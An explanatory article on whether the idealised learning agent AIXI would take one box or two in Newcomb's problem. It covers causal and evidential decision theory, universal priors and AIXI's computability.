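# Would AIXI one-box? Exhaustive search, Newcomb's problem and self-modification

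## Newcomb's problem, AIXI and what is being asked

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. A player chooses whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has filled the boxes based on its forecast of that choice. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, looks ahead through every course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Two plausible rules of rational choice lead to opposite decisions in Newcomb's problem. The question is which rule AIXI's calculation agrees with, and whether its exhaustive search would lead it to take one box, the choice that leaves players rich.

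### The two boxes

A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the player arrived, a predictor with an excellent record forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The player knows these rules and chooses after the contents are fixed.

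| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem is named after William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California. The philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969 and returned to it in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008).

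The case for two-boxing comes from comparing the rows one column at a time. If the opaque box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. The player does not need to know which column is the real one, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each. Two-boxing therefore *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Taking a dominant option looks like one of the safest principles of choice. In a 1974 Scientific American article, Nozick adds some support for two-boxing by asking what a player would do who knew that other people could see into the opaque box from the far side. Whether those people see a full box or an empty one, they can tell that the player would gain $1,000 by taking both.

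The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's accuracy. If it correctly predicts 99% of both one-boxers' and two-boxers' choices, a one-boxer finds the million 99 times in 100, for an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A two-boxer finds the opaque box empty 99 times in 100, for an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

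Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American objected that the dominance argument wrongly assumes that the states are probabilistically independent of the actions. In their view, whether the million is in the box is not independent of what the player does. Dominance reasoning does need some restriction of this sort. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases an evening off beats an evening of revision. Her argument uses dominance, but it is wrong because revising changes her chance of passing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* therefore requires that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts.

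The University of Notre Dame's lecture slides *Newcomb's problem* restrict dominance to cases in which the states are *causally* independent of the choice. This rules out the student's excuse but not the two-boxer's argument, since the player cannot move money that the predictor has already placed. (If the predictor worked by backward causation, so that the choice caused the box to be filled, the restricted rule would no longer support two-boxing.) The readers' objection relies on the stronger requirement that the choice not even be *evidence* about the state, and most of the disagreement between the two camps comes from this difference.

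### Causal and evidential decision theory

Both camps maximise expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its value, but they disagree about which probability to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the neutral notation P(S if A) for the probability of a state S if one performs an act A, where the "if" can be read in more than one way.

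*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives both readings in one notation. Let *a* be the action, *e* the percept that follows it (what the agent sees and gets), *u*(*e*) the value of that percept, and *s* a hidden state that the agent cannot inspect before it acts. In Newcomb's problem, *s* is the content of the opaque box.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** ranks acts by the outcomes to expect on learning that one performs them:

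$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}P(e\mid a)\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid a)=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a)$$

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever they cannot influence:

$$\arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_{s}P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The two formulas differ only in their last factor. An evidential agent uses P(*s* | *a*), its belief about the box given the action, while a causal agent uses P(*s*), its belief regardless of the action. The notation do(*a*), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, stands for an intervention. To model it, we start from the full model, P(*s*) P(*a* | *s*) P(*e* | *s*, *a*), in which the hidden state influences both the action and the percept, and delete the middle factor, as if somebody had set the action from outside. The action is then no longer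 evidence about the hidden state.

With a 99% accurate predictor, P(full | one-boxing) is 0.99 and P(full | two-boxing) is 0.01. EDT uses these probabilities, which give the $990,000 and $11,000 above, so it favours one-boxing. CDT uses the same probability *p* that the box is full for both acts. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so CDT favours it regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

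The evidential formula is the older of the two as a general theory of choice. Armendt traces it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 account, in which the value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible consequences, each weighted by the agent's degree of belief in it conditional on the act. Newcomb's problem is one of the main reasons causal theorists wanted an alternative.

Two-boxers' best support comes from medical cases. The University of Notre Dame slides describe a disease whose sufferers almost always lose weight. Somebody who eats as much as possible because people who gain weight seldom have the disease has mistaken a symptom for a cause, and a two-boxer thinks the one-boxer makes the same mistake. The parallel is imperfect because weight gained by deliberate overeating is no longer evidence that the person is free of the disease. Newcomb's predictor forecasts deliberate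 choices, including the reasons behind them, so having a clever reason to one-box does not break the link between choice and prediction in the same way.

The same slides also give the one-boxers' blunter reply, that they walk away richer every time. The slides then describe a bystander who bets on the results and would sensibly bet that a given player does better by one-boxing. It is awkward to explain why the player, who has the same evidence, should believe otherwise.

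Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.03% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favoured two boxes by a much wider margin, 73% to 21%, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post on the same survey, though it counts only 48 of them in the target group. Everitt and colleagues cite the 2009 survey, which had 31.4% for two boxes and 21.3% for one, but PhilPapers warns against comparing its main 2020 figures with those from 2009 because the populations and counting methods differ.

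### How AIXI chooses

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the general set-up described in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), the agent chooses an action in every time step and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The sequence of past actions and percepts is the history. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward in an environment whose workings it does not know at the start. Newcomb's problem fits this form if the two actions are one-boxing and two-boxing, the observation is what the agent finds in the box or boxes it takes, and the reward is the money.

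AIXI's hypotheses about its surroundings are environment programs. Each one reads an action from the agent, outputs a percept (an observation and a reward), and only then reads the next action. AIXI considers every such program. Before any experience, it weights them by the *universal prior*, in which a program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of its weight. This prior is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and it gives every program some weight.

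At step *t* of a life that lasts *m* steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- *a*, *o* and *r* are an action, an observation and a reward, each with the number of its step.
- *U* is a universal Turing machine, a fixed general-purpose computer that can run any program.
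- *q* is an environment program, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, so that 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*) is its weight in the universal prior.
- The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, given all the actions from step 1 to step *m*, output exactly the listed observations and rewards.
- "arg max" means the action for which the expression to its right is largest.

Learning happens in the last sum. The actions and percepts before step *t* are already facts, so any program that would have produced a different past drops out, and the survivors keep their weights. Uncertainty about the future comes from the survivors too. Many of them agree on everything so far and disagree about what comes next, and their combined weights act as AIXI's probabilities. (Strictly, the weights need rescaling to add up to one, but the rescaling factor is the same for every action now open to AIXI and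 cannot change which one wins.)

The rest of the formula is planning, and it is easiest to read from the inside out. Take an agent with two actions, two possible percepts and two steps left. There are 16 possible sequences of actions and percepts, and AIXI gives each one its total reward and its weight. For each combination of first action, first percept and second action, it averages over the second percept, which leaves eight numbers. For each combination of first action and first percept, it keeps the number for the better second action, which leaves four. It then averages over the first percept, which leaves one number for each first action, and takes the action with the larger number. AIXI alternates between averaging and maximising because it controls its actions but not its percepts. Since it chooses the second action after seeing the first percept, its plan can branch, with a different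 second action for each possible first percept.

"Exhaustive search" therefore covers every possible sequence of actions and percepts, and every program that might be producing the percepts. The number of sequences is finite but grows fast, and with ten steps left, the agent in the example faces 1,048,576 possible futures. The list of programs is infinite, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever produce its next output, so no computer can run AIXI. Leike shows that AIXI is not even *limit computable*, meaning that no algorithm, however long it runs, can produce a series of guesses that is sure to settle on AIXI's action. There are, however, limit-computable agents whose expected reward falls short of AIXI's by no more than a chosen margin. Since AIXI itself is a definition, asking what it would do means asking for the value of a formula.

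Leike also proves that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the choice of prior. The machine *U* determines each program's length, and therefore its weight in the prior, so an unlucky or adversarial choice of *U* can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Anyone making a claim about how AIXI plays a particular game therefore has to specify which programs have most of the weight.

### Why searching everything does not settle it

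Exhaustive search does not by itself determine whether an agent one-boxes. One-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000, but the largest entry in the payoff table, $1,001,000, is in the two-boxing row. To compare the actions, the search needs a single expected value for each, which depends on whether the probability of a full box changes with the action. If it does, a 99% predictor gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If the probability is fixed at, say, one half, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Both searches are complete, since there are only two options, but they return opposite answers. More computing power would not change this, because the searches differ in how they score an action, and the scoring rule is an input to the search.

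Everitt and colleagues trace this gap to a missing probability distribution. In the simplest form of decision theory, which they credit to the statistician Leonard Savage, the agent has a function that maps each action *a* to a probability distribution P*ₐ* over percepts, and it chooses the action that maximises expected utility under that distribution. Newcomb's problem does not specify P*ₐ*, so Savage's rule alone does not determine which boxes to take. The rule becomes CDT if P*ₐ* is P(· | do(*a*)) and EDT if it is P(· | *a*).

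For many tasks the choice is obvious because the agent is *dualistic*, meaning that it is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. The environment has no other information about the agent. This describes a chess program well, since the board responds only to the program's moves. An *embedded* agent is part of the environment it reasons about. It selects its actions, but they are also effects of the world's earlier state, so they can be evidence about that state.

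The player in Newcomb's problem is in the embedded position, because the predictor knew something about the player before the player acted and did not learn it from the action. Everitt and colleagues argue that this structure is common outside thought experiments, as when spouses judge whether a partner will be faithful or employers judge whether a new employee is trustworthy, usually better than chance. An artificial agent is even more exposed to prediction, since a predictor might read its source code.

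AIXI, by contrast, is dualistic: an environment program receives AIXI's actions as input and has no other access to AIXI. The formula has no counterpart to P(*a* | *s*), the probability of the agent's own action given the hidden state, because AIXI tries out its actions as inputs and never assigns them probabilities. The weighted environment programs do provide a P*ₐ*. The definition of AIXI alone does not settle whether this distribution behaves like the causal or the evidential one in Newcomb's problem, because that depends on how the programs consistent with AIXI's history use the action.

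### Three separate questions

"Would AIXI one-box?" can mean several things, and an answer to one of them does not carry over to the others.

The question can be about a single play. Given a history that describes the boxes and the predictor, which action has the higher value under AIXI's formula? The answer may change with whether one lets the payoffs depend on the act as an input, the act as evidence, or the agent's whole *policy*, the rule that fixes its action after every possible history.

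The question can also be about learning. If AIXI plays repeatedly, it sees what was in the opaque box after each choice and discards programs that predicted the contents wrongly. An agent that takes both boxes on its first play might not do so on its hundredth. If it switches, it may have changed its mind about Newcomb's problem, or it may only have learned that the repeated game pays differently.

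The question can also be about what AIXI would turn itself into. According to the University of Notre Dame slides, a committed two-boxer with enough time beforehand might rationally work on becoming a one-boxer, so that the predictor fills the box. An agent able to rewrite its own decision procedure could do this quickly and thoroughly. Whether AIXI would do so, and whether a two-boxer that turns itself into a one-boxer has reasoned its way to one-boxing, are separate questions from what AIXI's formula returns once the boxes are on the table.

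## What AIXI computes when it faces the boxes once

Suppose that AIXI has enough experience to understand a description of Newcomb's problem, has good evidence that the description is accurate, and must now choose in the last step of its life, so that no later reward enters the sum. The AIXI formula then reduces to comparing two totals. For each environment program that fits its history, AIXI computes the reward that program would output for one-boxing and the reward the same program would output for two-boxing. It weights these rewards by the program's prior weight, sums them separately for each action, and takes the action with the larger total.

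Evidence affects this sum only by eliminating programs, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes. A program that has never output a wrong percept therefore keeps its full prior weight, even if a human would find its account of the predictor absurd. AIXI's choice in a single play thus depends on which programs remain and how short they are.

### Three kinds of surviving program

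An experienced AIXI gives almost no weight to programs in which the opaque box holds anything other than $1,000,000 or nothing. The remaining programs differ in whether the box's contents depend on the action AIXI feeds in. In a *fixed-contents program*, the box is either full for both actions or empty for both. In an *action-dependent program*, the box turns out full if the input is one-boxing and empty if it is two-boxing.

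| Surviving program | Pays for one-boxing | Pays for two-boxing | Effect of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed contents, box full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | +$1,000 |
| Fixed contents, box empty | $0 | $1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Action-dependent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | −$999,000 |

Let *f*, *e* and *d* be the shares of the surviving weight that belong to the full, empty and action-dependent programs, so that *f* + *e* + *d* = 1. The two values are

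$$V(\text{one})=1{,}000{,}000\,(f+d)$$

$$V(\text{two})=1{,}001{,}000\,f+1{,}000\,e+1{,}000\,d=1{,}000{,}000\,f+1{,}000$$

and the difference between them is

$$V(\text{one})-V(\text{two})=1{,}000{,}000\,d-1{,}000$$

AIXI therefore one-boxes exactly when *d* is above 0.001, that is, when action-dependent programs hold more than 0.1% of the weight. (This threshold and the dollar figures below come from arithmetic on the payoffs, not from a published theorem about AIXI.) The shares *f* and *e* have dropped out, so it makes no difference whether AIXI expects a full box or an empty one. An AIXI that is 99.8% sure that the contents do not depend on its action will still one-box.

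Action-dependent programs can miss even this low threshold by being slightly longer than the fixed-contents programs, because weights in the universal prior fall off quickly with length. Suppose the action-dependent programs together have 2 to the power −*k* times the weight of the fixed-contents programs. If each kind has one short program that accounts for most of its weight, *k* is the number of extra bits in the shortest action-dependent program. One-boxing wins if 2 to the power *k* is less than 999, so *k* can be at most 9.

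| Extra bits, *k* | Share of action-dependent programs | Value of one-boxing minus value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +$499,000 |
| 5 | 3.0% | +$29,303 |
| 9 | 0.19% | +$949 |
| 10 | 0.098% | −$24 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | −$999 |

Nine bits is barely more than one typed character. The cut-off also depends on the sums in the boxes, because one-boxing wins only when *d* exceeds the visible sum divided by the hidden one. With $1 in the transparent box, one-boxing wins for *k* up to 19, and with $100,000 it wins only for *k* up to 3. A causal decision theorist who is sure that the choice cannot affect the contents takes both boxes at any of these stakes. AIXI's prior gives some weight to every program, so AIXI is never completely sure of this and can one-box if the visible sum is small enough.

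An imperfect predictor hardly changes the result. If the action-dependent programs describe a predictor that is right 99% of the time, two-boxing under those programs costs $979,000 instead of $999,000. The threshold rises from 0.1% to 0.102%, and the maximum *k* is still 9.

Programs that reverse the link matter more. In these, the box is full if AIXI two-boxes and empty if it one-boxes, and they are about as short as the correct ones. If their share is *g*, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only when *d* − *g* is above 0.001. Without evidence about the predictor, AIXI has little reason to favour either version, so the two nearly cancel out and AIXI takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. To favour the correct version, it needs the description of the problem and evidence that the description is true.

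### Why a program can settle the contents late

The rule about time order in AIXI's definition does not exclude action-dependent programs from the list, even though the predictor fills the box before the player chooses. The rule covers the order of inputs and outputs, but not the order of events in the world that a program describes.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and the environment program as two machines that take turns to read and write on shared tapes. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. Hutter calls machines that behave in this way *chronological*. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the condition as an equation:

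$$\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{1:k})=\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\qquad\text{for }k\ge t$$

Here ν is an environment. The left side is the probability of the percepts before step *t* given all the actions up to step *k*, and the right side is their probability given only the actions before step *t*. In words, no percept may depend on a later action.

AIXI learns what was in the opaque box from the percept that follows its choice. The rule lets that percept depend on the choice, and it doesn't require a program to compute the contents before reading the action. A program can describe a predictor who closes the box on Monday and a player who chooses on Tuesday, but wait until it has read the action to compute what the predictor must have put in. Programmers call this lazy evaluation and use it to avoid computing values before they are needed.

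Another kind of program copies its simulation when the predictor fills the box, so that the box is full in one copy and empty in the other. The program runs both copies until AIXI acts, deletes the one in which the prediction was wrong, and outputs a percept from the other. A program can also treat the world as a set of constraints, including that the box's contents match AIXI's choice, and solve them once AIXI has acted. None of these programs contains a signal that travels back in time.

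Under the rule, though, everything AIXI sees before it acts must be the same whichever action it is about to take. If AIXI sees the predictor smirk on closing an empty box, or feels the box's weight, a program in which the choice determines Monday's contents cannot produce that percept without already having the action. The only action-dependent programs left would be those in which money appears or vanishes at the last moment. Late computation therefore works only if the predictor's forecast leaves no trace that AIXI can observe before acting.

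Hutter's definition allows late computation, but a designer could rule it out by requiring every program to record the hidden state of the world before it reads the action. That would set *d* to zero, and AIXI would two-box at any stakes, as CDT does. If instead every surviving program is action-dependent, AIXI compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes, as EDT does with a perfect predictor.

### Which programs should have more weight

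People who have argued over this case agree about the formula but not about the weights. Those who expect AIXI to two-box start from what an experienced AIXI would have learned. Its most successful programs would resemble physics, since physical laws account for many observations in little space. In such a program, the predictor examines the player and then either puts money in the box or leaves it empty. The contents are already set when the program reads AIXI's action, so they are the same whichever action AIXI takes. For the contents to depend on the action, the program would need an exception that makes the predictor use AIXI's action as input instead of examining AIXI as it does every other player. This exception would make the program longer without accounting for anything AIXI has seen.

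On this view, AIXI may even know that it is about to find the box empty. The predictor can reason that two-boxing pays $1,000 more in every fixed-contents program, conclude that AIXI will two-box, and leave the box empty. AIXI can follow the same reasoning, and it still two-boxes, because $1,000 is better than nothing. (Whether anybody can predict an agent that no computer can run is a separate problem.)

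One reply in favour of one-boxing is that Newcomb's problem stipulates that the player has ample evidence of the predictor's skill. On this view, if AIXI gives most of its weight to programs in which the boxes' contents could fail to match its choice, it has not accepted the problem's description and by definition needs more evidence.

This reply does not work as it stands. Take a fixed-contents program in which the box is empty because the predictor foresaw two-boxing. If AIXI does two-box, the predictor was right, so the program fits any amount of evidence that the predictor is always right. Choice and contents come apart only when AIXI feeds in the action that it will not in fact take. A record of accuracy concerns the choices that players actually make, while AIXI's formula also needs a payoff for the other one. (An agent whose programs also generated its own actions could fill this gap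 by conditioning on the act, but AIXI's programs do not generate them.)

A better argument for one-boxing relies on generalisation. Suppose that AIXI first watches the predictor play with 1,000 other people, some of whom one-box and some two-box, and that the contents match the choice every time. A program that stores the choices and the contents as two unrelated lists may need 1,000 bits more than a program that stores one list and copies it, which would make its weight 2^1000 times smaller. A single mismatch would add only about ten bits to the copying program, to record which game it was. AIXI will therefore be almost certain that choice and contents go together for these players. Both sides accept this, but they disagree about what the short programs do when AIXI's own turn comes.

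If a program's rule is that the contents match the player's choice, the easiest way to apply it to AIXI is to read the choice from the input. A program that fixes the contents in advance would need an exception to that rule. If the rule is instead that the predictor runs a certain procedure on the player's brain, the program runs that procedure on whatever hardware AIXI appears to have and gets one fixed result. In that case, a program whose contents depend on AIXI's action would need the exception. The matching rule is favoured when AIXI cannot tell how the predictor makes its forecasts. Once AIXI can reproduce the forecasts, the procedure is favoured, because a program that can calculate 1,000 choices does not need to store them. Understanding the predictor better therefore pushes AIXI towards two-boxing.

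Observations made before the choice cannot offset the length penalty, although some who expect one-boxing reply that the penalty is small, perhaps under a hundred bits, and that AIXI can take in hundreds of bits through a camera in a fraction of a second. An observation favours one program over another only if the two predict it differently. Every action-dependent program has a fixed-contents twin that behaves identically up to the choice and then overrides the last percept, and every fixed-contents program has an action-dependent twin of the same sort. Twins produce the same percepts until AIXI chooses, so no camera data can rule out only one of them, and their relative weight depends only on the length of the override.

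The override has to specify the step at which it applies. Naming one step in a life of a million steps takes about 20 bits, unless the number has a short description, and at 20 bits two-boxing has the higher expected payoff by $999. Adding an exception to a physics-like program will therefore not make AIXI one-box. The link between choice and contents has to come from a rule that the program already uses. An AIXI that understands how the predictor works seems more likely to two-box. If AIXI knows only the predictor's record, the action-dependent programs might well come within nine bits of the others, or even be shorter.

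### Programs that stop when the prediction is wrong

A program can also store a prediction, set the contents to match it, read the action, and loop forever if the action is different. This is a crude way to ensure that the predictor never makes a mistake, but AIXI's definition allows it because Hutter lets environment programs compute *partial* functions, which have no value for some inputs. Leike and Hutter describe environments with *semimeasures*, which resemble probability distributions but can add up to less than one. They mention that the missing probability can represent the chance that the environment ends or that the agent dies, and add that nothing depends on the interpretation.

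Such programs seem to favour one-boxing, since AIXI could never see a mismatch in them. Their effect depends on how AIXI treats a program that stops producing output. The last sum in AIXI's formula includes only programs that output the listed percepts. A program that stops before then adds nothing to the action's value, and AIXI does not redistribute its weight among the other programs, so stopping has the same effect as giving a reward of zero.

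If the stored prediction is one-boxing, the program pays $1,000,000 for one-boxing and effectively $0 for two-boxing. If the stored prediction is two-boxing, it pays effectively $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so two-boxing earns $1,000 more, as it does under a fixed-contents program. Let *b* be the share of stopping programs that store a prediction of one-boxing, and suppose there are no action-dependent programs. One-boxing then wins if 1,000,000 *b* is greater than 1,000 (1 − *b*), or when *b* is above 0.0999%, which is almost the same threshold as before.

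AIXI's choice would change if it rescaled the weights separately for each action to make up for the lost probability. Suppose that all the surviving programs are of the stopping kind, with 1/2,000 of the weight on those that predict one-boxing and the rest on those that predict two-boxing. AIXI values one-boxing at $500 and two-boxing at $999.50, so it two-boxes. If it rescaled the weights for each action so that those of the programs still running added up to one, one-boxing would be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, so it would one-box. Rescaling this way amounts to conditioning on the act, as EDT does, whereas rescaling by past evidence treats both actions alike.

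Counting silence as zero also makes AIXI's decision depend on the reward scale. Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose finding no money gives reward 0 and finding $1,001,000 gives reward 1. If only stopping programs survive, AIXI one-boxes when the weight on one-boxing predictions is more than a thousandth of the weight on two-boxing predictions. If finding no money instead gives reward 0.5 and $1,001,000 still gives 1, that fraction rises to about one half, because silence is now much worse than an empty box. This change of scale would not affect the decision of an agent whose probabilities add up to one.

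Whether stopping programs have enough weight again depends on their length. Their supporters argue that the stopping condition takes a constant number of bits, so a constant amount of evidence should offset it. But a program without the condition is shorter and produces the same percepts as long as the predictor is right. The condition might add very few bits in one case, where a program treats the match between choice and contents as a constraint. The program can satisfy this constraint for the other players by generating choices that fit. AIXI's choice comes from outside the program, so a mismatch leaves it with no solution and nothing to output.

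### Searching over policies instead of actions

AIXI's definition already has a version that searches over whole policies, and it leads AIXI to two-box just as comparing actions does. Comparing policies might seem to favor one-boxing, because the predictor responds to the kind of player it faces, and players whose policy is to one-box get rich.

In this version, *p* is a policy, *q* is an environment program, *w*(*q*) is its weight, and *V* is the total reward that *p* collects from *q*:

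$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{q}w(q)\,V^{pq}$$

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* calls this the functional form and shows that it is equivalent to the iterative form, which works through the actions and percepts step by step. An agent with two actions, two possible percepts and two steps left has eight policies, because it can combine either first action with any of four rules for choosing the second action from the first percept. Comparing the eight totals directly gives the same best first action as working backwards from the last step.

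The two searches agree because a policy affects an environment program only through the actions it outputs. The policy's expected reward is a sum over possible histories, and each term depends only on the actions taken in that history. Improving the policy's response to one percept therefore leaves its results after the other percept unchanged, so the best policy picks the best action in each situation.

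In a single play, the policy of one-boxing just outputs the action of one-boxing, so each program returns the same result for the policy as for the action. A fixed-contents program keeps the same amount in the box whichever policy AIXI evaluates. If AIXI splits its weight evenly between fixed-contents programs with a full box and those with an empty one, one-boxing is therefore worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, whether AIXI evaluates policies or actions.

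A predictor that reads the policy itself would break the equivalence. Suppose a light turns red or green before the choice, and the predictor fills the box if the player *would* one-box on green. When the light is red, the money depends on an action the player never takes. AIXI's environment programs receive only the actions it takes, so none of them can respond to what the policy would do on green. Searching over policies can make a difference only for an agent whose model of the world lets the policy affect the payoffs other than through the actions taken.

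### How far the choice of universal machine can tip the result

The answer now depends on a few bits of program length, which depend on the universal machine *U*. Hutter presented AIXI in 2003 as a theory without adjustable parameters, but Leike and Hutter later concluded that it is relative to the choice of *U*.

The choice of universal machine matters little for pure prediction. One universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so changing machines adds at most a constant to the length of any program and to the bound on the number of wrong predictions. A forecaster with a long run of data can tolerate a fixed number of extra mistakes, but a player who faces the boxes only once cannot, and a ten-bit change in the relative length of the programs can be enough to reverse the player's decision.

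A small change to the prior is enough to make AIXI one-box. AIXI makes forecasts with a *universal mixture*, a weighted combination of all environments of the allowed kind. Leike and Hutter show that giving any one of these environments extra weight produces another universal mixture. One such environment copies the original mixture's forecasts until the boxes open and then fills the opaque box according to the action. No evidence before the choice can reduce its share, because its forecasts up to that point match the original's. If it makes up 1% of the new mixture, an AIXI that otherwise believed only in fixed contents will expect $9,000 more from one-boxing. Making AIXI two-box takes a larger change, because the fixed-contents programs have to end up with at least 99.9% of the weight.

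Leike and Hutter construct their *dogmatic prior* by choosing any computable policy and adding an environment that behaves like the original mixture as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first deviation, this environment gives zero reward forever. An agent that never deviates sees no evidence against it. The added environment gets 1/(1 + ε) of the weight, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses, and AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε.

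Suppose the policy is to one-box, ε is 0.01, and the original mixture is evenly split between full and empty fixed-contents programs. AIXI values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at about $4,960. It therefore one-boxes, but not because of the predictor. Leike and Hutter prove that, for agents with a finite lifetime, every policy is the only optimal one under some universal mixture. So one version of AIXI always one-boxes and another always two-boxes.

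They also construct an *indifference prior*, under which AIXI has no preference between one-boxing and two-boxing. Every program on the modified machine begins with a string of bits, one for each step of the agent's life, and these bits determine whether the machine swaps the two actions before passing them on. For every program that pays $1,001,000 for two-boxing, an equally long one pays $1,001,000 for one-boxing. The two actions always tie, so AIXI's choice depends on how it breaks ties.

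Leike and Hutter regard both machines as unnatural, and the indifference prior's machine has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime. Defining a natural machine is harder. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another option is to require short translators in both directions between *U* and some reference machine. This limits how much bias a designer can hide in *U*, but somebody still has to choose the reference machine. The requirement may also fail to exclude the dogmatic machine, which by Leike and Hutter's bound needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs when ε is 0.01.

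## Whether AIXI can be predicted, and whether it can predict the predictor

Newcomb's problem requires a predictor that is reliable for the player it faces. A good record with human players does not guarantee that a computable predictor will be reliable for AIXI, because no computer can run a copy of AIXI to test what it would choose. AIXI, however, considers all programs, including every computable predictor, so it may know the forecast before it chooses.

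### How far AIXI lies beyond a computer

Mathematicians use the *arithmetical hierarchy* to rank uncomputable problems by the help a computer would need to solve them. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, which no computer can do on its own. But a computer with this device still cannot tell which programs that use the device will stop. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation for programs that use it, and so on without end. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter work out where AIXI belongs in this hierarchy.

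In the table, level 1 is the halting oracle for ordinary programs, level 2 for programs that use level 1, and level 3 for programs that use level 2.

| Version of AIXI | Oracle that suffices for the exact choice | Oracle that suffices for a choice within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Infinite future, original definition of value | Level 3 | Level 2 |
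| Infinite future, recursive definition of value | Level 2 | Level 1 |

The AIXI formula with a last step *m* belongs in the top row. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for at least one choice of universal machine, an ordinary computer is not enough for any of the six entries. The exact choice is harder because two actions may tie. A tie is easy to break but hard to detect, because detecting it means finding out that two infinite sums are equal.

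For Newcomb's problem, the last column matters more. If two-boxing is worth $1,000 more to AIXI, an agent that never falls more than $500 short of the best must also two-box. Agents at level 1 are limit computable, so a computer's guesses eventually settle on the agent's action, but nobody can tell from the guesses whether they have settled. A predictor that has to fill the box on Monday must use the guess it has then, which may still change.

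A computer can still predict AIXI correctly. An agent with a fixed lifetime has only finitely many policies, so some finite table lists everything AIXI will do. Leike and Hutter therefore treat AIXI as a function from lifetimes to policies, and no algorithm can compute that function. In a single play of Newcomb's problem, either a program that always forecasts one-boxing or one that always forecasts two-boxing will be right about AIXI, but it is hard for the predictor to know which.

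A predictor with a strong enough oracle could run AIXI, but then AIXI would have trouble modelling the predictor. AIXI models its environment as a Turing machine, and no Turing machine can compute AIXI. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) points out that AIXI therefore cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI. For the same reason, it cannot accurately model a predictor that runs AIXI. It could store such a predictor's past forecasts as a list, but in general it would have no program that generates them.

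### Predicting AIXI by argument

The predictor may not need to run AIXI. Anybody can predict that an AIXI that knows the rules of chess and wants to win will beat them, without knowing any of its moves in advance. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor could predict two-boxing by reasoning that programs in which the boxes' contents are fixed hold nearly all of AIXI's weight.

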